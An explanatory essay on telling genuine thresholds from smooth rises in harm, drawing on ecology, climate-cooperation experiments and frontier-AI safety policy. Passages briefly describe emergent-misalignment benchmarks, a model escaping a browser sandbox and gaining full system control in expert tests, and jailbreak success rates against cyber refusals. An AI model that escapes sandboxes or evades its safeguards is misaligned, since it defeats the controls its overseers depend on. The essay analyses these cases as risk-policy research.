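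Rankings can be stable in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark that ranks models by how susceptible they are to emergent misalignment. The paper tested 15 combinations of a misalignment cut-off and a coherence cut-off, and found an average rank correlation of 0.984. The lowest was 0.976, which in a ranking of eight models would mean that two neighbours had swapped places. The paper also measured how much the scores varied, because a stable ranking can hide large shifts in the size of an effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), misalignment rates changed as the cut-off moved from 50 to 90, but the trends from before to after training held.

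An effect can be real even if it disappears at extreme cut-offs. In *Biodiversity enhances ecosystem multifunctionality across trophic levels and habitats*, ecologists counted how many functions of an ecosystem reached a given percentage of their maximum, and varied that percentage from 1 to 99. If the cut-off is so high that no ecosystem reaches it, or so low that they all do, biodiversity seems to make no difference, whatever its real effect. The informative cut-offs are those that some outcomes reach and others don't.

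### Measure the same outcomes on another scale

Changing the scale can remove a steep, smooth climb, as it did with the jumps in some language models' abilities, but it doesn't remove gaps or flat stretches. It usually doesn't remove a kink either. If harm has a slope of 0.5 below some point and 2 above it, a smooth new scale multiplies both slopes by the same number at that point, so they still differ unless the new scale is flat there, which reduces both to zero.

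A logarithmic axis can hide a threshold by making a curve look straight, but according to *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution*, the threshold and its location remain in the data. Visual inspection is therefore unreliable, and the article recommends formal tests, such as comparing how well different models fit.

The new scale also has to be one that somebody could reasonably want to use. Any steep rise can be straightened by some choice of scale, so finding such a scale doesn't show that the threshold is artificial. If the smoother scale measures something other than harm, a transition that disappears on it may still be real.

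Fukui's experiment shows how much can depend on this choice. Fukui calculates a pathology index and a "dissociation" index from the same three components, but with different signs. Protective speech lowers the pathology index because it protects people, but it raises the dissociation index because Fukui interprets talking about protection without acting on it as insight without action. In the English runs, instructing more agents made the group look better on the pathology index and worse on the dissociation index.

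Fukui also tried 27 combinations of weights for the three ingredients in the pathology index, and the two groups of languages remained distinct in all of them. But every combination counted protective speech as good, so this check can't settle whether it should count as good or bad. That depends on what the speech does for the people it is meant to protect.

### Fit smooth and threshold models to data

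If there are observations on both sides of a suspected threshold, researchers can fit a smooth curve and a curve with a threshold and see which does better. The threshold model nearly always fits at least slightly better, because it has more numbers to adjust. One common correction is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower AIC is better, so each extra parameter has to earn its two points by raising the likelihood.

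Fukui used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to look for a threshold in the share of instructed agents, using 1,174 simulated conversations in which that share was 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent. Fukui compared a straight line with a line that could bend at 50 per cent, and specified in advance that the bent line's AIC had to be more than 2 points lower (lower is better). It was 1.5 points lower for pathology and 1.9 points higher for dissociation. Fukui concludes that dissociation rises in proportion to the share of instructed agents, with no safe dose.

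For dissociation, the bend barely improved the fit. For pathology, the evidence leaned towards the bend but fell just short, and a conventional significance test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Neither result is good evidence that there is no threshold, because fitting a bent line would fail to detect many possible thresholds.

Suppose the true effect is a steep S-curve centred on 50 per cent, with values of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 at the five levels. This is as clear a threshold as the experiment could produce. But the curve bends upwards before 50 per cent and downwards after it, and a line with one bend can't do both. With equal numbers of conversations at each level, the best bent line is straight, so the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit and the straight line scores 2 points better. The test can therefore detect a change of slope at 50 per cent, but not a steep rise that is symmetrical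 around that point.

The threshold might also lie between 80 and 100 per cent. In Fukui's earlier experiment with Japanese and English, half of the total rise in pathology in Japanese came in that range. The 16-language experiment had no level between 70 and 100, so it couldn't locate a threshold there. But the step in the Japanese data may be noise. It measured 0.75, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, because each level had only 15 conversations and they varied a lot. And if each language has its own threshold, pooling the languages would smooth out the curve, as pooling did for the 1,000 lakes that tipped one after another.

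A better design would test several levels around the suspected threshold, allow for a jump as well as a bend, and estimate the threshold's location from the data. Estimating the location requires a stricter standard of proof, because trying many locations makes a good fit by chance more likely.

In *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings*, Mallik, Sen and colleagues (2011) propose a way to find where a response leaves its baseline. At each dose, they test whether the response is still at the baseline and record the p-value. Below the threshold, the p-values are scattered evenly between 0 and 1, and well above it they are close to 0. They then estimate the threshold's location by fitting a single step to the p-values.

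This method assumes that there is a threshold to find. If the response rises smoothly from a dose of zero, the method can still report a threshold, but its location will mostly depend on how much data the researchers have. Suppose that the response equals the square of the dose, that single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and that a response is detectable once it reaches two standard errors. With 16 measurements per dose, the response becomes detectable at a dose of 0.71, and with 1,600 at 0.22. An apparent threshold that moves towards zero as the data accumulate is a sign of a smooth curve.

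### A search through 36 sets of ecological data

The largest search of this kind comes from ecology, where many environmental policies assume that ecosystems have thresholds. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) gathered 4,601 measured effects from published meta-analyses and divided them into 36 cases. Each effect compares a response, such as plant growth, between an undisturbed ecosystem and one disturbed by something such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. The project began with a suspicion that policy and evidence didn't match. According to *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, a blog post about the study, gradual responses had dominated in the experiments and field studies that its authors discussed some 20 years earlier.

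Hillebrand and colleagues applied three statistical tests to each of 36 cases. In 23, the response changed with the strength of the disturbance, as it would with or without a threshold. They then tested whether the variation in responses also changed, because crossing a threshold should add a new kind of response to the old one. The variation changed in eight cases, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only at the most extreme disturbances. Only the remaining three fitted the pattern of a threshold: mammals losing habitat, corals in warmer water, and the respiration of microbes in fertilised soil. With 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about two significant results. Finally, they checked whether the responses fell into two separate clusters, as they would if ecosystems had two distinct states, and found no sign of this in any case.

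Hillebrand and colleagues checked what their tests could detect by running them on simulated data, some of which contained thresholds. The tests worked well on clean data. The test for clusters lost its power at moderate levels of noise, and the test for changing variation also declined quickly as noise increased, unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. Hillebrand and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out tipping points. Other ecologists have replied that there is extensive evidence of abrupt shifts in individual ecosystems, and that pooling many cases can hide thresholds that differ between places.

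Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The study is good evidence that ecosystems of a given type don't share one sharp, easily visible threshold that a single limit could mark. It is weak evidence about any particular lake or reef. In the idw press release *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up.

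A failed search for a threshold is stronger evidence against one when the search had more statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* reports average power of only 15 per cent in the ecological and evolutionary studies it examined. That figure is for detecting ordinary effects, and detecting the shape of an effect, such as a threshold, usually takes more data.

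Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threshold exists and runs a test with 15 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If the test finds nothing, that probability should fall only to 47 per cent. With 90 per cent power, the same result should lower it to about 10 per cent. Researchers who report finding no threshold should therefore state how large a threshold their search would probably have found.

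### Look for signs of tipping

A system close to a tipping point often recovers slowly from small shocks. The tipping equation, d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³, shows why. A small disturbance from a resting state *x* shrinks at a rate of 3*x*² − 1. As the driver *r* approaches its critical value of 0.385, the lower resting state approaches −0.58, where this rate is zero.

| Driver *r* | Recovery rate | Time to halve a small disturbance | Variance under random shocks |
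|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 11 |

The last column gives the variance relative to its value at *r* = 0, assuming small shocks. Variance grows because each disturbance is still fading when the next one arrives. A researcher who can't disturb a lake on purpose can therefore check whether its natural fluctuations are getting larger and lasting longer.

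Slow recovery is evidence of a steep response, but it doesn't prove that there will be a jump. In the tipping equation, the slope of the resting state against the driver is exactly one divided by the recovery rate, so a system that recovers ten times as slowly responds ten times as strongly to a small change in the driver. The same is true of systems that never tip. In one such system, d*x*/d*t* = *r* − 0.1*x* − *x*³, the recovery rate falls from 2.9 at *r* = −1 to 0.1 at *r* = 0, then rises back to 2.9 at *r* = 1. The resting state changes steeply near *r* = 0 but passes through every value on the way. Larger fluctuations are even weaker evidence, because they may only mean that the shocks have grown.

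A system can also cross a real threshold without first recovering more slowly from small disturbances. A river doesn't recover more slowly from a small wave as it nears the top of a levee, and a large shock can tip a system that is still recovering quickly. The lack of a slowdown is therefore evidence against a threshold only if there is reason to expect the system to tip by gradually losing stability.

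Reversing the driver gives stronger evidence. A system with two possible states, like the lake, takes a different path back, and no increasing scale for harm can make the two paths match. If harm falls along the same path it rose, the system probably doesn't depend on its past in this way, though harm may still change steeply or jump in both directions.

A slow system can show this pattern without having two states, because it lags behind the driver in both directions. Suppose a system follows its driver according to d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*. If the driver rises and then falls by 0.1 per unit of time, the two paths end up 0.2 apart. At a tenth of the speed, the gap shrinks to 0.02. In the tipping equation, the gap at *r* = 0.3 stays at about 1.9 however slowly the driver moves. A researcher should therefore repeat the experiment at a slower pace before concluding that there are two states. Nobody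 can run this experiment on a catastrophe, because it requires deliberately tipping the system to see whether it comes back.

### Thresholds that nobody has crossed

Warning signs are useful because they can appear before a system reaches the threshold. In the tipping equation, the square of the recovery rate falls almost in a straight line as the driver approaches its critical value. Someone who measured the recovery rate at *r* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3 could extend that line to zero and predict a critical value of 0.373, close to the true 0.385, without tipping the system. But this works only because the equation is known. In the system that never tips, the recovery rate also falls steadily for a while, and a researcher who measured only that decline might wrongly predict a jump.

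Developers of AI systems face this problem each time they train a model more capable than any before it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind aims to prevent severe harm from such systems. Its approach assumes "approximate continuity", roughly that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find flaws before the stakes get much higher. The methods also need to work only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems.

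Shah and colleagues base the assumption partly on the observation that AI progress doesn't appear to involve jumps as large as one from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. The measurements from 2026 are mostly compatible with this. Epoch's index of general capabilities kept rising at close to its earlier pace, and the leap in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games was on a single benchmark, not in general capability. Neither result tests the assumption directly, because both track scores over time. The assumption is about what happens as computing power and research effort increase, so a proper test would plot general capability against those inputs.

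The distinction matters because Shah and colleagues place no limit on the speed of progress in calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so produce more and better AI systems, which would speed up research again. Suppose that capability rises by one point each time the inputs double, and that the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six, the third three, and so on. Capability is a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings, but the first five points take about 23 months and the next five about three weeks. People could experience that as a sudden catastrophe even though continuity had held. Harm could also rise sharply while capability rose smoothly, as in the 32-step network attack.

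Safe experience at lower levels is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a catastrophic threshold exists on a capability scale from 0 to 10. If it exists, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The first step, from 0 to 1, then has a 5 per cent chance of crossing it. If developers reach 9 without a catastrophe, they have strong evidence against a threshold, and the probability that one exists falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. But any remaining threshold must lie between 9 and 10, so the next step has about a 9 per cent chance of crossing it, compared with 5 per cent for the first. Repeating the tests at lower levels wouldn't change that figure, because under these assumptions no result from below 9 can show whether there is a threshold above it.

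## Thresholds chosen as rules for action

A developer that has reached 9 on that scale without a catastrophe must still decide whether to go on to 10. It can't find out beforehand whether there is a threshold or where it is. People in this position need a rule, and they can have good reasons for it even if the exact cutoff is partly a convention, just as a speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that crashes suddenly become deadly at 51.

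### A cliff in an unknown place

Suppose that harm is zero until *x* reaches a threshold and *K* from then on, but nobody knows where the threshold is. Expected harm is then

*K* × (probability that the threshold is at or below *x*).

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4, expected harm is zero up to *x* = 2, rises in a straight line to *K* at 4, and stays there. With *K* = 100, each tenth of a unit between 2 and 4 adds 5 points of expected harm. The catastrophe is still all or nothing, but someone who has to choose *x* without knowing the threshold can't use that fact.

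If people think the threshold is more likely to be in the middle of the range than near the edges, expected harm follows an S-curve instead. If their uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, this is exactly the S-curve that a modeller might add to a harm measure, and its steepness *s* reflects how well people know the threshold's location. A steepness of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8, and a steepness of 10 to about 0.18. A modeller who uses a gentle curve may therefore believe that harm jumps suddenly but be unsure where. Research that narrows the range makes the curve steeper, even though the threshold itself hasn't changed.

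This uncertainty also affects where people should stop. Suppose going as far as *x* brings a total benefit of 200*x* − 25*x*², which peaks at *x* = 4. If everyone knows the threshold is at 3, they should stop just short of it for any *K* above 25, so the rule is the same for a catastrophe of 50 points and one of 5,000. If the threshold could be anywhere from 2 to 4, they should stop where a further step adds as much expected harm as benefit, which is at 4 − *K*/100 for *K* up to 200.

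| Size of the catastrophe, *K* | Best place to stop | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 3 | 50% |
| 150 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 200 or more | 2 | 0% |

The best stopping point falls gradually as the stakes rise. It becomes a fixed limit only when *K* reaches 200, and that limit is 2, the lowest possible value of the threshold. A sudden jump in harm therefore need not justify a fixed limit, and when it does, the limit may be some distance from the threshold's most likely value.

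### Ten students and a blurred threshold

A single decision-maker can work this out and act on it. A group has the further problem that each member who acts cautiously gives something up, while everyone shares the benefit. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculated how much uncertainty a group could tolerate before cooperation broke down, then tested the prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg.

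Groups of ten played the same poker-chip game, with a payment of 5 cents per chip and a €15 loss. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, so a group that bought only cheap chips would stop at 100, short of the 150 it needed on average. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. After they bought their chips, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from the announced range.

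An expensive chip costs the buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent payment. If the range is *w* chips wide, each chip within it lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15/*w*. Buying makes sense for a selfish player, provided the others also do their part, only if

*w* ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
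|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 game still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the games with wider ranges, students bought some chips even though the theory predicts that selfish players will buy none, mostly because ten of the chips were so cheap.

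Behaviour changed abruptly at the dividing line, although expected harm changed gradually with the number of chips contributed on both sides of it. Across the line, each extra chip reduced expected harm by slightly less, which made the chip worth less to the student than its price. In the 140-to-160 game, one more chip within the range was worth €8 to the group, but only 80 cents to the student who paid €1 for it.

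Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to enforce limits themselves. Their example is the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Going by their numbers, a group might need only a little enforcement. Suppose the students in the 140-to-160 game agree on 16 chips each, which makes the group safe. A student who skips the six expensive chips saves €6 and loses €4.80, a gain of €1.20. A fine of slightly more than €1.20 for buying fewer than 16 would make skipping them unprofitable, even though the catastrophe it helps to prevent costs each student €15. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed €8. The experiment included no fines, so this is only arithmetic, but it explains why an agreed threshold can be useful where there is no natural one.

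### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers and regulators who set a threshold for action have to choose which variable it applies to. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, illustrate risk thresholds with a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

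Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Neither figure marks a physical change in the reactor. Having two thresholds lets the regulators avoid treating every plant as simply safe or unsafe.

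By 2024 a few AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the risk those companies were willing to accept. They considered risk thresholds more principled, since harm is what people care about, but thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommended first choosing an acceptable level of risk, then working out which capabilities would push risk above it, and relying mainly on tests of those capabilities. They would use the computing power used in training only to select models for closer scrutiny.

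Capability thresholds have since become common. The research organisation METR, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found them in nine of twelve published company safety policies. The companies had rarely explained how they chose the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues try to provide a basis for choosing them for cyberattacks by calculating the harm that a capability would cause.

### From expected harm to a limit on access

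They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 50 per cent and damage of $4 million per success. That comes to $100 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an online interface. Attackers make 10 per cent more attempts, and 60 per cent of the extra ones succeed, so the added harm is

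5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The same calculation for the other nine kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. As an acceptable limit, Anterola and colleagues borrow the $1 billion figure from California's SB-53. Harm in their model is proportional to exposure, so the most exposure that would keep it within the limit is

1 / 67.9 ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 per cent of the exposure that public access creates. Safeguards would have to prevent the other 98.5 per cent. By their estimates, filtering harmful requests would still leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting the model to vetted users would leave about $0.3 billion. They call these estimates uncited priors that auditors would need to check.

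The 1.5 per cent limit depends heavily on the assumptions, though public access exceeds it under all those considered here. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the global cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the limit anywhere from about 7 per cent down to 0.7 per cent. The model also omits AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel all the added phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, $18.25 billion of harm would remain and the limit would rise to 5.5 per cent. The $1 billion is also hard to compare with the $67.9 billion, because the law applies the $1 billion to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the $1 billion as a rough yardstick.

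None of these calculations contains a sudden jump in harm. A model with 1.6 per cent exposure would cause slightly more expected harm than one with 1.4 per cent, and the limit falls between them because legislators chose a round number. Still, a company can use the derivation to work out how good its safeguards have to be, which it could not do if told only that a model is dangerous.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check assumptions about attempts, success rates or casualties against the historical record.

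### The first completed attack

Anterola and colleagues also propose a threshold on capability itself. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole 32-step network attack in the AI Security Institute's test at a rate distinguishable from zero. They prefer this to a cut-off such as 5 per cent, because someone would have to justify choosing 5 rather than 4 or 6. They also regard the first completions, in 2026, as a real change in what models could do.

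Their own harm model shows no jump there. If *P* is the completion rate and every other assumption stays fixed, the added harm in billions of dollars is approximately

49.9 + 30*P*.

This gives a total of $49.9 billion for a model that never completes an attack, $55.9 billion for one that completes two in ten attempts and $67.9 billion for one that completes six. Going from no completions to a rate of 5 per cent adds only $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent. Even before the first completion, the total is about 50 times the $1 billion limit, because most of the assumed harm comes from crimes that don't require this capability. Anterola and colleagues say that the capability threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. If so, it needs another justification, and the best one is that outsiders can verify a completed attack more easily than an estimate of damage.

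Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough to meet the threshold. But with the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. After one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent. Their rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion, and it becomes less strict as the number of attempts grows. A model with a true completion rate of 1 per cent would meet it about 10 per cent of the time in ten attempts and 63 per cent of the time in a hundred.

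A stricter version could require the lower end to exceed 5 per cent, which takes three completions in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview managed exactly three in its first test. If one of those had failed, it would have missed this threshold but still met the simpler rule. Anterola and colleagues are right that a threshold at the first success invites fewer disputes, but only if everyone fixes the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand. Success rates in this test rose with the budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens.

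The proposed threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. It is based on a standard that the companies have already accepted rather than on expected harm. Anthropic's policy refers to making two years' progress in one, and OpenAI's to progress at five times the normal speed for several months. If "several" means three, both amount to an extra year of progress, since three months at five times the normal speed produces fifteen months' progress. Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index than a model released 134 days earlier. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so it did not meet the threshold.

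This rule can miss large gains made just below its threshold. A company that progressed at 4.9 times the normal rate for a year would gain 3.9 extra years of progress without crossing the threshold, while one that sustained five times the normal rate for three months would cross it after gaining one extra year. A limit on extra progress would cover both cases.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI applied its own threshold in the summer of 2026. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of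 attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first Critical model.

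OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control. It also scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating much less text.

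These results show a large improvement, but none of the tests measured damage, so they don't show that harm jumps at the Critical line. Most of the definition is a matter of degree, since a system can be more or less hardened and a model can break into three such systems or thirty. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise.

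The condition "without human intervention" is the best candidate for a sharp transition. Suppose that a criminal group has 1,000 hours of skilled labour a year and that an attack takes 100 hours. The group can carry out 10 attacks by itself, 100 if AI does 90 per cent of the work and 1,000 if AI does 99 per cent. Once AI does all the work, only computing power and the supply of targets limit the number of attacks. Harm could rise very steeply as the last few hours of human work disappear. Anterola and colleagues similarly warn that attack volume might come to depend on AI capability instead of the number of attackers. Even so, the increase has no jump anywhere before full autonomy, and OpenAI's threshold combines this condition with several vaguer ones. On the published evidence, the Critical threshold appears to be a chosen point on a continuous rise, probably where the rise is steep.

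Actual harm also depends on the measures that the designation triggers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around safety training, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 41 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers made one attempt each, Astra would do more harm than the weaker model only if each success did more than about 4.8 times as much damage. Persistence would reduce this advantage, because attackers who made ten independent attempts would get through to Astra 59 per cent of the time and to GPT-5.6 Sol almost always. OpenAI also blocks requests with classifiers and limits who can use the most advanced functions.

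Expected harm can fall at a decision threshold even while capability rises. A model just below the Critical threshold may be more dangerous in use than one just above it, because it reaches more people and has weaker safeguards.

### What a line is worth

Where harm rises gradually, any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but misplacing it usually does little damage. Suppose a model at level *x* would do 10*x* points of harm, and safeguards would prevent all of it at a loss of 50 points per model. The best threshold is then *x* = 5. If regulators set it at 6, a model at 5.5 goes without safeguards and does 55 points of harm to avoid a loss of 50, so the mistake results in a net loss of 5 points. If harm also jumps by 1,000 points at 5, the same mistake results in a net loss of 1,005. Setting a threshold by convention is therefore safest where harm rises gradually. Where there may be a real jump,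 regulators need evidence of its location or a wide margin.

But with a threshold, people know when they have to act. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, which led to extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the network attack more often than GPT-5.5, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, it triggered no formal cyber protocol because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company can be careful without such a rule, but outsiders then have no stated commitment to hold it to.

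Deciding in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that the risk of a finished, valuable product is acceptable, which is one of Koessler and colleagues' main arguments for risk thresholds. The protection is limited if the company can change the rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, when Astra was already close to the Critical line. A rewrite can also tighten a rule, and the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. But a commitment is more credible when the company bound by it doesn't also control its wording and judge whether a model has crossed the line.

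Vague wording makes a threshold hard to apply even if it is never rewritten. One test in Anthropic's policy is whether a model can "significantly help" people make biological or chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds. Anthropic added that many existing models would already meet the higher threshold if it were read literally, though it did not think this reading matched the risk it had in mind. Replacing the words with a risk estimate would not end such disputes, because a company would have an incentive to produce a low estimate.

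Acting cautiously also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders who need the same abilities as attackers have to wait for access.

A threshold can also mislead people into treating everything below it as safe. The United Nations climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that this implies interference below some threshold is safe, even if climate change there is still undesirable. Hurlstone and colleagues nevertheless think the wording has probably helped, because groups in the experiments did more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

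A margin reduces the danger. Suppose that harm becomes unacceptable at a capability of 5 and that tests measure capability with a standard error of 0.5. If the line is also at 5, half of the models at exactly 5 will test below it. Lowering the line to about 4.2 reduces that share to 5 per cent, but a model at 4.5, which doesn't need the safeguards, will then trigger them almost three times in four. The county that evacuates at four metres when its levee is five metres high accepts the same risk of a false alarm. OpenAI also accepted it when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. More than three weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

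OpenAI has since proposed a series of thresholds for the whole industry. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems' behaviour. The thresholds could rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity has no natural steps, so any threshold on it would be a choice, though it could still fall near a real transition like those that Du and colleagues found. Companies would first have to agree on a common test, because perplexity scores aren't directly comparable between models with different training data.
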